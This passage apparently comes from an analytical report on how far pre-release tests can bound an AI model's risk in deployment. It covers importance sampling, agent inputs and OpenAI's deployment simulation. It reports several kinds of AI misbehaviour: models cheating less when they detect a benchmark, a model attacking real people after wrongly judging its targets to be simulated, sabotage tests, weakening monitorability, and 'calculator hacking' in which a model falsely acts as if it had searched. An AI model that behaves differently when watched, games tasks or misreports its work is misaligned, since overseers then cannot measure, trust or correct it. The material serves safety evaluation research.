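The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The remaining unknown is how often G writes off-topic text, which the developer can estimate by sampling from G directly. No shift can occur, because G's distribution is the same in testing and in use.

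The drawback is that G must give good replies a high enough probability without seeing the question. Suppose users ask a million different tax questions equally often, and each has its own correct reply, which the main model gives almost every time. G can give those replies a probability of at most one in a million on average, so c has to be about a million or the system will reject most of them. Even with one attempt per question, G must then produce off-topic replies less than once in 10¹² samples to limit the system's rate to one in a million. Confirming that by plain sampling would take three trillion samples. A smaller c gives a tighter bound but makes the assistant refuse more legitimate questions. The scheme therefore suits assistants whose replies vary little from one user to the next.

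A reply can also stay on topic and still do harm, for example by giving wrong advice about tax. The bound applies to each reply separately, so an attacker who sends a million prompts to a system with a bound of one in a million could expect up to one success.

### Agents create their own inputs

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its input at each step depends on its earlier actions. D therefore depends partly on the model, so replacing the model changes D even if users make the same requests.

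Small differences in behaviour can accumulate over a long task. Suppose a new model departs from the old one's behaviour with probability one in a thousand at each step, and any departure leads to situations the old model never met. After 200 steps, 18% of tasks will have reached situations that are missing from the old logs, and reweighting those logs cannot supply them. For example, a model that finds a password in one step and logs in with it in the next will read files that a more cautious model would never have opened.

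Conversations have the same structure, with a person in place of the tools. Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to several turns with a simulated user, a model of how people reply to each answer. The estimate would then apply to the simulated user, and any difference between that user and real users would be a further distribution shift.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In principle this is another shift of inputs, because the model computes its reply from its input and so can act differently only if the test contains some clue that real use lacks. But if every test input contains such a clue, inputs without one have zero probability under T. The ratio D(x)/T(x) is then infinite for real-use inputs without the clue, and reweighting the sample can't account for them because the sample contains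 none.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share g of tests regardless of how it would otherwise have acted. Then n clean trials would bound its risk at 3/((1 − g)n). If g were one half, this would be only twice the bound for a model that never recognises tests. But if the model recognises exactly the scenarios in which it would do harm, perhaps because testers' dramatic scenarios are the least realistic, clean trials give no bound on its risk.

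Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 11 November 2026) reports an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

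Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable ones in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured.

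A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can do real harm. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nothing was real.

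A tester cannot correct for a model recognising that it is being tested without knowing the direction and size of the effect on its behaviour, and published results often leave both out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

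*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models sabotage safety research when they act as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and measures how well they can tell such a test from real use. In two later models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at sabotage, but said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

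Much of the evidence about whether models recognise tests comes from the reasoning they write before acting, and this evidence may be becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If a model stops writing down its suspicions that it is being tested, a low measured rate of recognition could mean either that the test is realistic or that the model recognises it without saying so.

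### Simulating a deployment

One remedy for several of these shifts is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI grades real traffic in the same way and compares the results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses the method in its safety reviews, alongside targeted tests and red-teaming.

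The simulated conversations contain few clues that they are a test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test. They also searched its reasoning for suspicions that it was in an alignment test and for thoughts about how it was being overseen.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Suspects an alignment test | Thinks about oversight |
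|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The simulation is far closer to real use than the other tests, but the transfer bounds require it to be closer still. The total variation distance between two distributions is at least the difference in the probability they give to any one event. Allowing for sampling error, the gap between 5.38% and 5.12% implies a distance of at least about 0.1%. At that distance, a total variation bound would allow a real risk of one in a thousand even if the test risk were one in a million.

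Actual forecasts did much better than that worst case. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the average error was a factor of 1.75. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half, the forecast usually got the direction right. In the 13 such cases where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the forecast was right in 12, while predictions based on those prompts were right in 7.

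However, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was more accurate than simulation for 9 of the 20 categories. The researchers had predicted in advance that simulation would do better overall, but their results did not support this. Simulation was more useful for large changes, giving the more accurate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

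The largest error, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real technical environments. They separated this cause from the change in conversations by running GPT-5.4 on its own later traffic as well as on its predecessor's. If the simulated environment had matched the real one, the change in conversations alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

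That is encouraging evidence about ordinary shifts between successive versions of one product, at rates of a few cases per 100,000 or more. It is weaker evidence about rarer harm, because a change in use too small for a comparison of this size to detect could double the rate. New and harmful uses would have to make up at least 35 in 100,000 conversations to double a rate of 35 in 100,000, but only one in a million to double a rate of one in a million.

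The sample for the chat forecasts also leaves out real use by business customers, programmers' direct access to the model, conversations with attached files, and users who do not share their data for improving models. These figures don't measure the risk in that traffic. Outside researchers, who have no access to OpenAI's logs, can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44.

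Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model cannot safely repeat old tasks on live systems. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the imitating model had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The judge could not tell these records apart, but this does not show that the new model would have caused the same amount of harm on the live system.

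Even a perfect simulation would be a random sample, so it could miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set their detection threshold at about 3 in 100,000. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling again. But they add that this would still miss failures caused by a new ability or tool if nothing in the old conversations would prompt the model to use it.
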